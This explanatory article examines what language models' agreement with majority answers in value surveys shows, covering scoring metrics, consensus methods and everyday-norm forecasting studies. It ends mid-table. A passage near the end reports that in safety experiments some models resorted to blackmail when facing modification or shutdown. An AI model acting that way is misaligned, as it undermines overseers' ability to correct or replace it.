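# What near-ceiling agreement with majority survey values does and does not show about language models

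## Value surveys, majority answers and three explanations of agreement

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In a further stage called post-training, companies train it to act as an assistant, often using human ratings. Social scientists have long asked people whether abortion is wrong, how much God matters in their lives or whether most people can be trusted. In recent years researchers have put the same questions to language models and compared the answers with those of a surveyed population. Sometimes the two match almost perfectly. This may be because the model understands what people value, but it could also get the same score by relying on a fixed picture of the group, or by giving the most common answer to every question, however many people reject that answer.

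### The surveys

Researchers use value surveys to ask a representative sample of a population what they consider right, important or tolerable. The best known is the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Its topics include trust, national identity, immigration and gender equality. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but researchers who test language models have generally used the seventh, from 2017 to 2022. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the seventh wave covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each.

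The European Social Survey is smaller and has stricter sampling rules. Every two years, its interviewers meet around 1,500 people aged 15 or over in each country face to face, according to its *The Human Values Scale* (2023). The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed this scale, in which respondents read short descriptions of a person and judge how much that person is like them. Two older American surveys are the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972, and the American National Election Studies, for which political scientists have interviewed voters since 1948. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, keeps a standing panel of US adults who answer its questionnaires mostly online.

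In spring 2025 Pew asked its panel about a list of behaviours. For each one, people could answer that it was morally acceptable, that it was morally wrong, or that it was not a moral issue. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, reported the results and set out the figures for each group in an *Appendix* (2026). On having an abortion, the answers looked like this:

| Group | Morally wrong | Not a moral issue | Morally acceptable |
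| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US adults | 47% | 31% | 21% |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Black Protestants | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| Atheists | 11% | 45% | 43% |

Each row is an answer distribution, the share of a group that chose each option. The majority answer is the option that more respondents chose than any other, which statisticians call the modal answer. For the country as a whole it is "morally wrong", even though slightly more than half chose something else. The lower rows are subgroups, parts of the population that share an attribute such as party or religion, and their majority answers can differ from the country's. Among Democrats, the majority answer is that abortion is not a moral issue, ahead of the view that it is acceptable.

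Americans agree much more on some of Pew's other questions. Ninety per cent call an extramarital affair wrong, and the two parties barely differ. But on patients ending their lives with a doctor's help, 35% say wrong and 34% say acceptable, a margin that a new sample could easily reverse. On homosexuality, the majority answer is "morally wrong", at 39%, because the 60% who didn't call it wrong split between the other two options. Majority answers also vary by country. In the Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 93% of Indonesians and 5% of Swedes call abortion morally unacceptable.

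### What researchers score, and how they ask

The simplest way to score a model is against the majority answer. On the abortion question, the model gets a point for picking "morally wrong". Its majority agreement is the share of questions on which it picks the majority answer. Where the options form a scale, as in the many World Values Survey questions that run from 1 to 10, researchers can instead compare the model's answer with the group's average. They can also compare the model with the whole distribution of answers, which on abortion means checking how close it comes to 47, 31 and 21 percent.

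A model can easily match one of these targets and miss another. If a country splits evenly between 1 and 10, its average is 5.5, though nobody holds a middling view. A model that always replies "morally wrong" gets a perfect majority score on abortion, even though more than half the country did not give that answer.

A language model can match a population's average survey answers without matching how answers to different questions are related. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small, fairly old models with World Values Survey respondents. When one of them, from Mistral, reasoned before answering and was sampled repeatedly, its averages were about as close to the American ones as those of other Western countries are. In a real population, however, answers are also linked. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may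 also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. On a measure of how far such links differ, pairs of countries scored between 0.64 and 0.95, while the model and the United States scored 1.62. Stronger models may well do better, but comparing averages would not show whether they do.

How researchers put the question matters too. They can ask it without mentioning any group and record the model's default answers. They can ask the model to predict how someone from Jordan would reply. Or they can tell the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, which makes it a simulated respondent. These three methods need not give the same result, since a person who knew Jordan well might predict its people's answers very accurately and still disagree with most of them.

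Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested all of these on 101 World Values Survey questions, in 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the gap between a model's single answer and the population's distribution, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible distance. The default answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in English had a gap of 0.34. The gap was 0.31 when the model simulated a respondent and 0.27 when it acted as a forecaster. Two of the other three models also did best as forecasters, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well in both roles, with a gap of 0.29.

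None of this looks like near-perfect agreement. Part of the gap comes from the measure, since one answer cannot match a divided population, which made a gap of zero impossible on contested questions. "Near the ceiling" means close to the best score attainable given how consistently people themselves answer. That describes models on certain tests in which they judge everyday situations, but not in these comparisons with national distributions.

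The phrase "the model's answer" is also ambiguous, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European Social Survey respondents, the researchers asked each question several times and kept the most common reply. Some models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, were not very consistent from one call to the next. This kind of majority vote counts the model's own replies and is unrelated to what most people think.

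### Three explanations

Suppose a model gives the American majority answer on nearly every question in a survey. It may have learned what Americans think, how many of them dissent and what moves them. If so, it should report that abortion divides the country, and most of its misses should fall on questions where opinion is almost evenly split, such as assisted dying. Its answers should shift by roughly the right amount between subgroups, including those whose views differ from those of the party they usually vote for. Black Protestants, for example, mostly vote Democratic but call abortion wrong about twice as often as Democrats in general. Given some facts about one person, the model should predict that person's other answers better than a simple baseline that needs no language model, such as the majority answer in the person's demographic group. It should also keep most of its accuracy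 on unfamiliar cases. Models learn from published text, which can include pollsters' tables, so a model might do well on a familiar question by recalling the result.

In stereotype matching, the model answers from a fixed expectation attached to a group's name, whether or not it fits the group's members. This can also produce high majority agreement, because stereotypes are often right about which way a group leans. But on contested questions, the model would make each group too uniform and push the groups too far apart. For example, it would predict that all Republicans call abortion wrong, when 29% do not. It would do well on subgroups that fit their stereotypes and badly on those that don't, such as Black Protestants. It would make the same prediction for any two people with the same label, whatever else it had learned about them, and it would get unfamiliar questions right only when the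 stereotype happened to extend to them.

Some of Wedgwood and colleagues' findings suggest this. Forecasting helped most on religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India whose values differ visibly from those of the English-speaking world. It helped little in Britain, Canada and the United States, where the adjustment a model needs is smaller and more selective. Forecasts of trust in institutions were poor. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and underestimated it in China, where it is high. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve a coarse but useful cultural schema. Such a schema could be a stereotype or real but incomplete knowledge, and we can't tell which from the country averages.

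If the agreement comes from habit, the model gives the conventional answer without representing what any group believes. Training on text may push a model towards the most common answer in that text, and post-training can strengthen the answers that human raters liked. Such a model would give the majority answer on adultery every time, but it would also give one confident answer on abortion, where opinion is split. Its answers would hardly change when it was asked about a different subgroup, and its predictions about individuals would be no better than a single guess applied to everybody. In an unfamiliar case it would give the conventional verdict, which matches the majority view unless an unusual detail turns most people against that verdict.

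There is decent evidence that models have habits, though not exactly this one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and tested 21 models. People varied widely in the values they preferred in a model's replies, even within the United States, but all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which political scientists contrast with a concern for survival and security. Models with that default should match the majority in a secular, liberal country and differ from it in a devout one. High agreement with one population may therefore depend a good deal on which population the researchers picked.

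All three explanations can be true of the same model. It might know the American distribution well, fall back on a stereotype for Jordan, and answer from habit when nobody mentions a group. Understanding and habit can also lead to identical answers. Someone who knew the abortion figures exactly, had to name one option and wanted to be right as often as possible would say "morally wrong" every time. To distinguish that person from someone answering from habit, one would have to ask for the percentages, or change the group, the individual or the case.

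### What "understanding values" could mean

So far "understanding" has meant the ability to predict people's judgements, and a survey score bears directly on that, but many philosophers think understanding requires more. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that he distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which requires that the answers rest on morally relevant considerations. May worked with researchers at Google DeepMind on a paper in *Nature* about how to test for competence. They want to use cases that are new to the models and worded in many different ways, partly because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple choice and when it asked for a short written answer.

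Survey agreement is a match between verdicts, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that research on models' ethical competence relies far too heavily on verdicts. They reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested models' verdicts on cases, and 52 scored those verdicts against a reference, such as the judgements of crowd-workers or experts. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the actual basis for its verdict. They object partly on philosophical grounds, because reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions. A group's verdict is therefore not a correct answer, and combining the same people's views differently may produce a different verdict. They would rather test whether a model stays within the range of reasonable views, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes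 reasonable mistakes.

The review left out some papers that dealt narrowly with alignment or cultural identity, so it applies to value surveys partly by analogy. Half of its objection does not apply when a model forecasts survey results, because the share of Americans who call abortion wrong is a fact that a forecast can get right or wrong. That half does apply when researchers take a model's default answers and treat a match with the majority as a sign of moral quality. The complaint that nobody examines how a model reached its verdict applies in both cases.

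In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) tried to examine what lies behind agreement. They tested five abilities, including picking out the morally relevant features of a situation and noticing when information is missing, and concluded that the usual tidy scenarios may substantially overstate how well models reason. Survey questions are even tidier, since an item such as "having an abortion" gives no circumstances.

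Lazar has since argued a more hopeful case in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which returns to a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. The open-ended answers of three leading models had satisfied about 70% of the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own checklists, these captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. That is good evidence that models can name the reasons people find relevant. It is weaker evidence that they reason well, because the checklists of a very small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, captured 81%, which suggests that listing considerations may be the easy part of moral reasoning.

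A good reason given by a model is also not always the reason for its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) studied 13 models and found that nearly all their explanations used the language of universal principles, which psychologists associate with the highest stages of moral development. In some of the models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

Holding a value also requires caring about it and acting on it when that requires sacrifice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. No questionnaire could establish whether a model or a person has these qualities. Researchers can, however, examine which values a model puts first when it cannot have them all. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people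 and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements, with only eight places in the top category, so that promoting one statement meant demoting another. Two systems can agree on many separate questions and still rank their priorities quite differently under that constraint. Some models matched the human ranking well overall but departed from it on particular groups of values.

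## What a majority score can and cannot detect

For a given survey question, let p(k) be the share of a population that chooses option k, and let r(k) be the share of a model's replies that give option k when researchers ask the question many times. A model that always gives the same reply has an r of 1 for that option and 0 for the others. Most scores in this field compare r with p, but some use only a small part of p.

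### Three scores for the same answers

Majority agreement uses only the identity of the most popular option:

majority agreement = (questions on which the model gives the option with the largest p(k)) ÷ (all questions)

The expected match is the chance that the model gives the same answer as a person drawn at random. On one question, adding up over all the options, it is

expected match = Σ p(k) × r(k)

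Total variation distance compares the two distributions in full:

total variation = ½ Σ |p(k) − r(k)|

This is the share of the model's replies that would have to move to a different option for its distribution to match the population's. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

Take a survey of ten questions with two options each. On five of them the population splits 60/40, and on the other five it splits 90/10. Three simple responders would score as follows:

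| Responder | Majority agreement | Expected match | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the majority answer | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Samples from the true distribution | 75% | 67% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The first responder matches 60% of people on half of the questions and 90% on the other half, which averages to 75%. Its distance from the population is 0.4 on the divided questions and 0.1 on the others. The second responder agrees with a random person when both give the majority answer or both give the minority answer, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on the divided questions and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% on the others.

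The responder that always gives the majority answer ranks first on both majority agreement and expected match. On distance, it ties with the coin, because its error on the 60/40 questions equals the coin's error on the 90/10 questions.

The second row also describes a randomly chosen member of this population, who would score 75% on majority agreement on average. A model can score 25 points higher than the people it is supposed to resemble by always giving the majority answer, which leaves out their disagreements.

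Every mistake also lowers majority agreement by the same amount. Suppose the first responder gives the minority answer on one question. Its majority agreement falls to 90% whichever question it is. But its expected match falls from 75% to 73% if the question splits 60/40, and to 67% if it splits 90/10. A mistake on the nearly even question may be due to chance, while a mistake on the 90/10 question suggests that the model has badly misjudged the population.

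Total variation has a weakness of its own, which is that it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 1 on a five-point scale, a model that always says 2 and a model that always says 5 are both at a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the replies have to move. Let P(k) and R(k) be the shares of people and of replies at point k or lower, on a scale with K points. Then

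Wasserstein = Σ |P(k) − R(k)| ÷ (K − 1)

which gives 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. (Some researchers leave out the division.) The Jensen-Shannon distance comes from information theory and ignores order too. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, m(k) = ½ [p(k) + r(k)]:

Jensen-Shannon = √( ½ Σ p(k) log₂[p(k) ÷ m(k)] + ½ Σ r(k) log₂[r(k) ÷ m(k)] )

In the ten-question survey, the responder that always gives the majority answer has an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.36 and a total variation of 0.25. Its Wasserstein distance is also 0.25 because each question has only two options. Scores from studies that use different distances are therefore not comparable. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, note that Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance on 1,498 Pew questions, while Durmus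 and colleagues used one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance for more than 60 countries. All of these measures compare answers one question at a time, so they would miss what Kumagae and Kaneko call the respondent coverage gap, in which many real respondents have no close counterpart among the simulated ones.

### Why a good average beats most people

A model has a similar advantage when researchers score it against a group's average. Suppose people rate some behaviour from 1 to 10, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A person's expected squared distance from the average is the variance, 2² = 4. If a model always outputs 6.5, its squared distance is its squared bias, 0.5² = 0.25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 80% of people are further from the average than the model is.

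The model's lead over individual people grows with the number of questions, because someone who holds the average view on one question will usually be some way from it on the next. The model can outscore nearly everybody without any unusual insight, as long as its bias stays well below the standard deviation of people's answers. This applies to the tests of everyday norms on which some models come closer to the average rating than almost any individual does. Knowing the average is a real ability, but people who give their opinions aren't trying to guess it. A fairer comparison would ask them to guess it too.

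The model also has an advantage when researchers compare it with individuals. The expected squared difference between two random people is twice the variance, or 8 in this example. The expected squared difference between the model and a random person is the variance plus the squared bias, or 4.25. Even a program that always answers 6.5 is therefore closer, on average, to a random person than two random people are to each other.

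The effect appears in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and a language model judged the same pairs. The model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. Most of this 16-point gap comes from comparing a match with a majority to a match with an individual. On average, 65% of people took the majority side, so the better comparison is 72% with 65%. If exactly 65% did so on every pair, two random people would agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, which is close to the reported 56%.

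The same paper has stronger evidence for the model. The model's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument, so it was more likely to pick arguments that more people liked. This tendency falls short of knowing the shares, but a majority score could not have shown it.

### A majority vote as the standard

Even a majority vote among three people can raise a model's score. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured this effect on political texts. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Each researcher independently decided whether the concept was present in each text, and 13 models did the same with the same instructions.

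They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what random labels in the same proportions would produce. This correction for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. In a study of commercial diplomacy, for example, two human coders gave the same label 90% of the time, but alpha was only 0.37, because fewer than 14% of the labels were positive and the coders could easily agree by saying no. Majority agreement has no such correction, so any responder that gives the conventional answers will score high on a questionnaire full of one-sided questions.

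Nakamura and colleagues first compared each model with the individual coders. When they compared the same model outputs with the label that at least two of the three coders had chosen, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. Comparing a majority vote of the models with individual coders instead raised alpha by 0.07.

Suppose each coder independently gives the more natural reading of a text 80% of the time, and a model always gives it. The model would match a single coder 80% of the time, but it would match the majority of three coders 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. With 1,000 voters, about the sample size of a national survey, it would match the majority practically every time, even if each voter gave the more natural reading only 60% of the time.

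The higher figure does not necessarily mean that the labels are more accurate, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, because a vote can override a defensible minority reading. Their data also suggest that carelessness does not fully explain the outvoted readings. In the seven studies where people's labels were more reliable, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. People and models had trouble with the same texts, and a majority label does not record this.

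Some of the disagreement came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of the studies, alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The analogy with value surveys fails here, because clearer wording might remove some confusion about what a question on abortion means but would not make Americans agree about abortion.

### Ceilings set by people's own consistency

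People don't always give the same answer twice. If a respondent repeats only 75% of her answers two weeks later, it seems unfair to expect a model to predict all of them. Researchers therefore sometimes divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ retest consistency

A model that predicts 60% of her answers then gets 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raises every score, including a simple baseline's. If the most common answer in her demographic group matches hers 54% of the time, the baseline's adjusted score is 0.72. Someone who sees only the 0.80 could easily overestimate how much information the model has about her in particular.

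Retest consistency is not a true maximum either. Suppose the respondent wavers on a yes-or-no question and says yes on 80% of occasions. Two of her answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68 ≈ 1.18. The same effect occurred in the ten-question survey, where the variation came from disagreement within a population instead of one person's changes of mind.

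The choice of divisor also matters, particularly for correlations. If two rounds of the same survey correlate at 0.80, a perfect forecast of people's stable opinions would correlate with either round at √0.80, or about 0.89. A model with an observed correlation of 0.72 gets 0.80 if researchers divide by that ceiling, but 0.90 if they divide by the correlation between the two rounds. Both calculations are useful, since the second compares the model with a repeat of the survey, but readers need the raw score to tell which one was used.

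National averages need much less correction than individual answers. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average for 1,000 randomly chosen people has a standard error of about 0.06, because most of the variation in individual answers cancels out. If a model only predicts averages, dividing its score by an individual's retest consistency would overstate its accuracy.

### One profile for every society

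Studies of several societies often report a correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings across a list of situations. The table below uses invented figures to show how this correlation can mislead. Each figure is an average rating of how acceptable a behaviour is, from 0 to 9. The last column is for a model that gives the same ratings for every society.

| Situation | Society A | Society B | Society C | Model, for all three |
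| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking at a party | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Eating on a bus | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Kissing in a park | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shouting in a library | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with the model | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | |

The model's correlations are excellent even though it has no information about how the societies differ. They are high because all three societies expect different behaviour at a party than in a library. On kissing in a park, where A and C are four points apart, the model predicts no difference. Even a model that swapped the ratings of A and C would get a correlation of 0.72 for both.

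To find out whether a model has learned how the societies differ, researchers have to compare ratings across each row of the table. One way is to subtract each situation's average across societies from both the people's ratings and the model's before comparing them. For kissing in a park, this leaves the people's ratings at +2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. The model in the table is left with zeros everywhere, so it gets no credit. A model that had learned even roughly which societies were stricter would get some.

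### How much of the variation lies within countries

Real societies resemble this table more than the idea of distinct national cultures would suggest. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analyzed data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that distinguishes cultures. A single profile of human priorities could therefore score fairly well in most countries.

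Psychologists usually approach the question by splitting the variance in people's scores into a part between countries and a part within them. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework, which has four dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (roughly, competition over care) and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the dimension, 79% to 84% of the variance lay within countries and the rest between them.

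Each data point in their analysis was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so country probably explains an even smaller share of the variance when the data points are people. Taras and colleagues cite figures that fit this. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey responses, and Gerhart and Fang, who reanalysed his data, put it at 1% to 7%.

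These percentages limit how well a national average can predict an individual's score. If countries account for 20% of the variance, predictions based on exact national averages would correlate with individuals' scores at only √0.20, or about 0.45. On a scale with an overall standard deviation of 2, knowing someone's country would cut the typical error from 2.0 to 1.8. At Hofstede's 4.2%, the correlation would be about 0.20.

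Some other attributes are more informative. In Taras and colleagues' data, occupation accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, even though there were only seven job categories, compared with 32 countries and regions. Age and gender accounted for very little of the variation on any dimension. Nationality, age and sex alone would therefore give a model little basis for simulating a person's answers, at least on these work-related values.

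*On “Nationology”*, by Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, defends national averages against the objection that values vary within countries. It argues that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many people removes random noise and arbitrary individual variation to reveal a nation's central tendency. Unreliable answers do inflate the variance within countries, but much of that variance is systematic. For example, misreading the question can hardly explain the wide gap between white evangelical Protestants and atheists on abortion. National averages are fine for studying nations, but they leave out too much to support a claim that a model understands what a nation's people value.

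The country's share also depends on the topic. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, surveyed 8,883 people, nearly all students, in 33 countries. Countries differed most on religion, family roles, ethnic nationalism and norms of regular behaviour, and less on the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* used data from 147,260 people in 88 countries and found large differences on religious values, sexuality and beliefs about out-groups, and smaller ones on economic values and on science and technology. A country's name is therefore most informative on religion, where Wedgwood and colleagues also found that asking models to forecast helped a great deal.

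### Whether a population has one set of answers

Using a majority score assumes that a group has an answer worth matching. Cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists introduced in the 1980s, tests that assumption. Without an answer key, researchers correlate every respondent's answers with every other respondent's and look for a single factor that could explain the correlations. If one factor dominates, the group shares one set of answers, and its members differ mainly in how closely they follow it, which the theory calls competence. If two factors are equally strong, there is no single consensus. For example, two camps of equal size with unrelated answers would produce two factors, each explaining half of the variance.

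Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to the World Values Survey in ten countries and 12 topics. Write λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the sizes of the factors, starting with the largest, and c(n) for the competence of respondent n. Then

strength of consensus = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

consensus answer to a question = Σ c(n) × answer(n) ÷ Σ c(n)

The consensus answer is an average that gives more weight to people who follow the shared pattern, so it can differ from the majority answer. Pothugunta and Lalor calculated both answers for the human respondents in each country, and then for 60 sets of model answers, which came from ten models under six prompts that steered them towards that country. They checked how often the human and model consensus answers matched after rounding, and whether the consensus was stronger or weaker among the models than among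 the people.

Five of the countries, including Japan and Germany, have low ethnic diversity, and five, including Malaysia and the United States, have high diversity. The table gives the averages for half of the topics, with the low-diversity countries first in each cell:

| Topic | Same consensus answer | Strength of models' consensus minus people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +0.18 / +0.17 |
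| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +0.15 / +0.20 |
| Economic values | 32% / 28% | +0.08 / +0.14 |
| Ethical values and norms | 50% / 34% | −0.22 / −0.10 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −0.31 / −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the same answers as people did, but they agreed with one another much more than people did. A score for matching the consensus would be high on these topics even though the models overstated how much people agree. On science and economic values, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but mostly on answers that differed from the consensus. On ethical norms and happiness, they agreed less than people did, so the results do not support a general rule that models make every society look too uniform.

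Some models had higher competence than the average human respondent on some topics. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge, since competence here means closeness to the majority pattern. A model that predicts the majority's answers well can score higher than most people, because most people differ from the majority on some questions.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the ten models were several generations old by 2026. The 60 sets of answers differ because the models and prompts differ, so their spread doesn't measure how much disagreement any one model would predict within a country. Question format may also account for a good part of the gap between religion and both economic values and science. The World Values Survey asks yes-or-no questions about belief in God, heaven and hell, but its questions on economic values and science mostly use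 ten-point scales, where an exact match after rounding is much harder.

The formula for competence also does not account for whether a respondent leans with the shared pattern or against it. If a country had two equal camps that gave opposite answers to every question, a single factor would explain all of the variance, everyone would have the maximum competence, and the estimated consensus would fall at a midpoint that nobody chose. Real populations are never split this neatly, but a polarised topic could still look more united than it is unless researchers also check which way each person leans.

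## Judgements of everyday situations

Language models get some of their best scores on questions about manners, such as whether it is all right to eat on a bus. Most people in a society agree about such things, and their answers depend less on politics or religion than their answers about abortion do. The models did worse when researchers asked about many societies instead of one, and when they chose situations that divide people.

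### Forecasting American manners

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 555 scenarios, which combine 37 behaviours with 15 situations. Examples include belching in an elevator, flirting at a job interview and reading in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans, chosen for a balance of gender, age, politics and education, each rated a random selection of the scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario.

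In May 2025 the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the replies. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in people's average ratings and differed from those averages by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 raters came that close. Because people could answer only in whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and two raters were more accurate than the rounded estimates.

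In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models. With rounded estimates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 98.7% of the raters, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance, slightly more than GPT-4.5 had, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points. It was good at predicting which behaviours people find more acceptable than others, but less exact at predicting where on the scale people would put them.

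The models and the people were doing different tasks, since the models forecast an average while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting a shared rule as they perceive it, and much less their personal taste. They cite psychological research in which people's judgements drew on what they believed others thought. This is plausible, since someone who loves singing on buses may still rate it as inappropriate. The defence is much weaker for a question like abortion, where people who know they are in the minority have no reason to change their answer. Even if every rater is trying to report the same rule, a decent estimate of the average still has a built-in advantage over single ratings. Strimling and colleagues accept that future research could ask people to forecast the average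 too.

One rough way to judge the forecasts is to ask how many people's average rating would be equally accurate. The survey averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, which with 40 raters implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. If errors follow a bell curve, the average of six or seven randomly chosen Americans would miss the survey average by about as much as GPT-4.5 did, and the average of about four would match Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.5 was therefore much more accurate than one person but some way short of a perfect forecast, which would still miss by about 0.26 points because the survey averages contain sampling error.

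The table shows some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less acceptable than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 error | GPT-5 error | Claude Sonnet 4 error | Gemini 2.5 Pro error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
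| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Writing at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend, which the other three models rated roughly correctly. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels make kissing in a cinema look more welcome than it is. The word "mumbling" usually sounds negative, but mumbling is the politest way to talk in a cinema. They also think that people who rated reading in church pictured hymns and scripture, while most of the models treated it as reading a novel.

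Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. Some correlation is unavoidable because the researchers measured every model against the same imperfect survey averages, but given the figures above, this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The rest probably reflects what the models have in common, mainly their training text. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a norm.

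The models probably generalised from a vast amount of writing about how people behave, with some help from older ratings of similar scenarios. Some recall is possible, because psychologists have published ratings of this kind since at least 1974, when Price and Bouffard ran the study that Strimling and colleagues extended. But recall can't fully explain the results. If the models had relied on ratings from 1974, they would probably have made their largest errors on newer behaviours, such as taking a selfie or working on a laptop. Yet all ten of GPT-4.5's largest errors concerned behaviours that were just as familiar then, such as reading, running and kissing. The models are also unlikely to have seen much writing about some of the scenarios, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, and a model that had memorised the 2023 survey would probably not have rated waving to a friend at 3.

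Knowing a norm is also different from following it. Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, welcomed the result but objected to a blog post in which some of the researchers blurred this distinction. In safety experiments, some models resorted to blackmail when faced with being modified or switched off, although they surely had the information that blackmail is frowned upon. He quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared ethics tests for models with the examinations of imperial China, which selected officials who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics, whether or not they lived by it.

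### The same question in 90 societies

A model could do very well on the American test by knowing only what is conventional nearly everywhere. Three of the same researchers therefore used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating of each of the 150 scenarios. They then preregistered two predictions, both of which held for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

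| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies | Estimated differences as a share of measured ones | Respondents beaten, average society (lowest to highest) |
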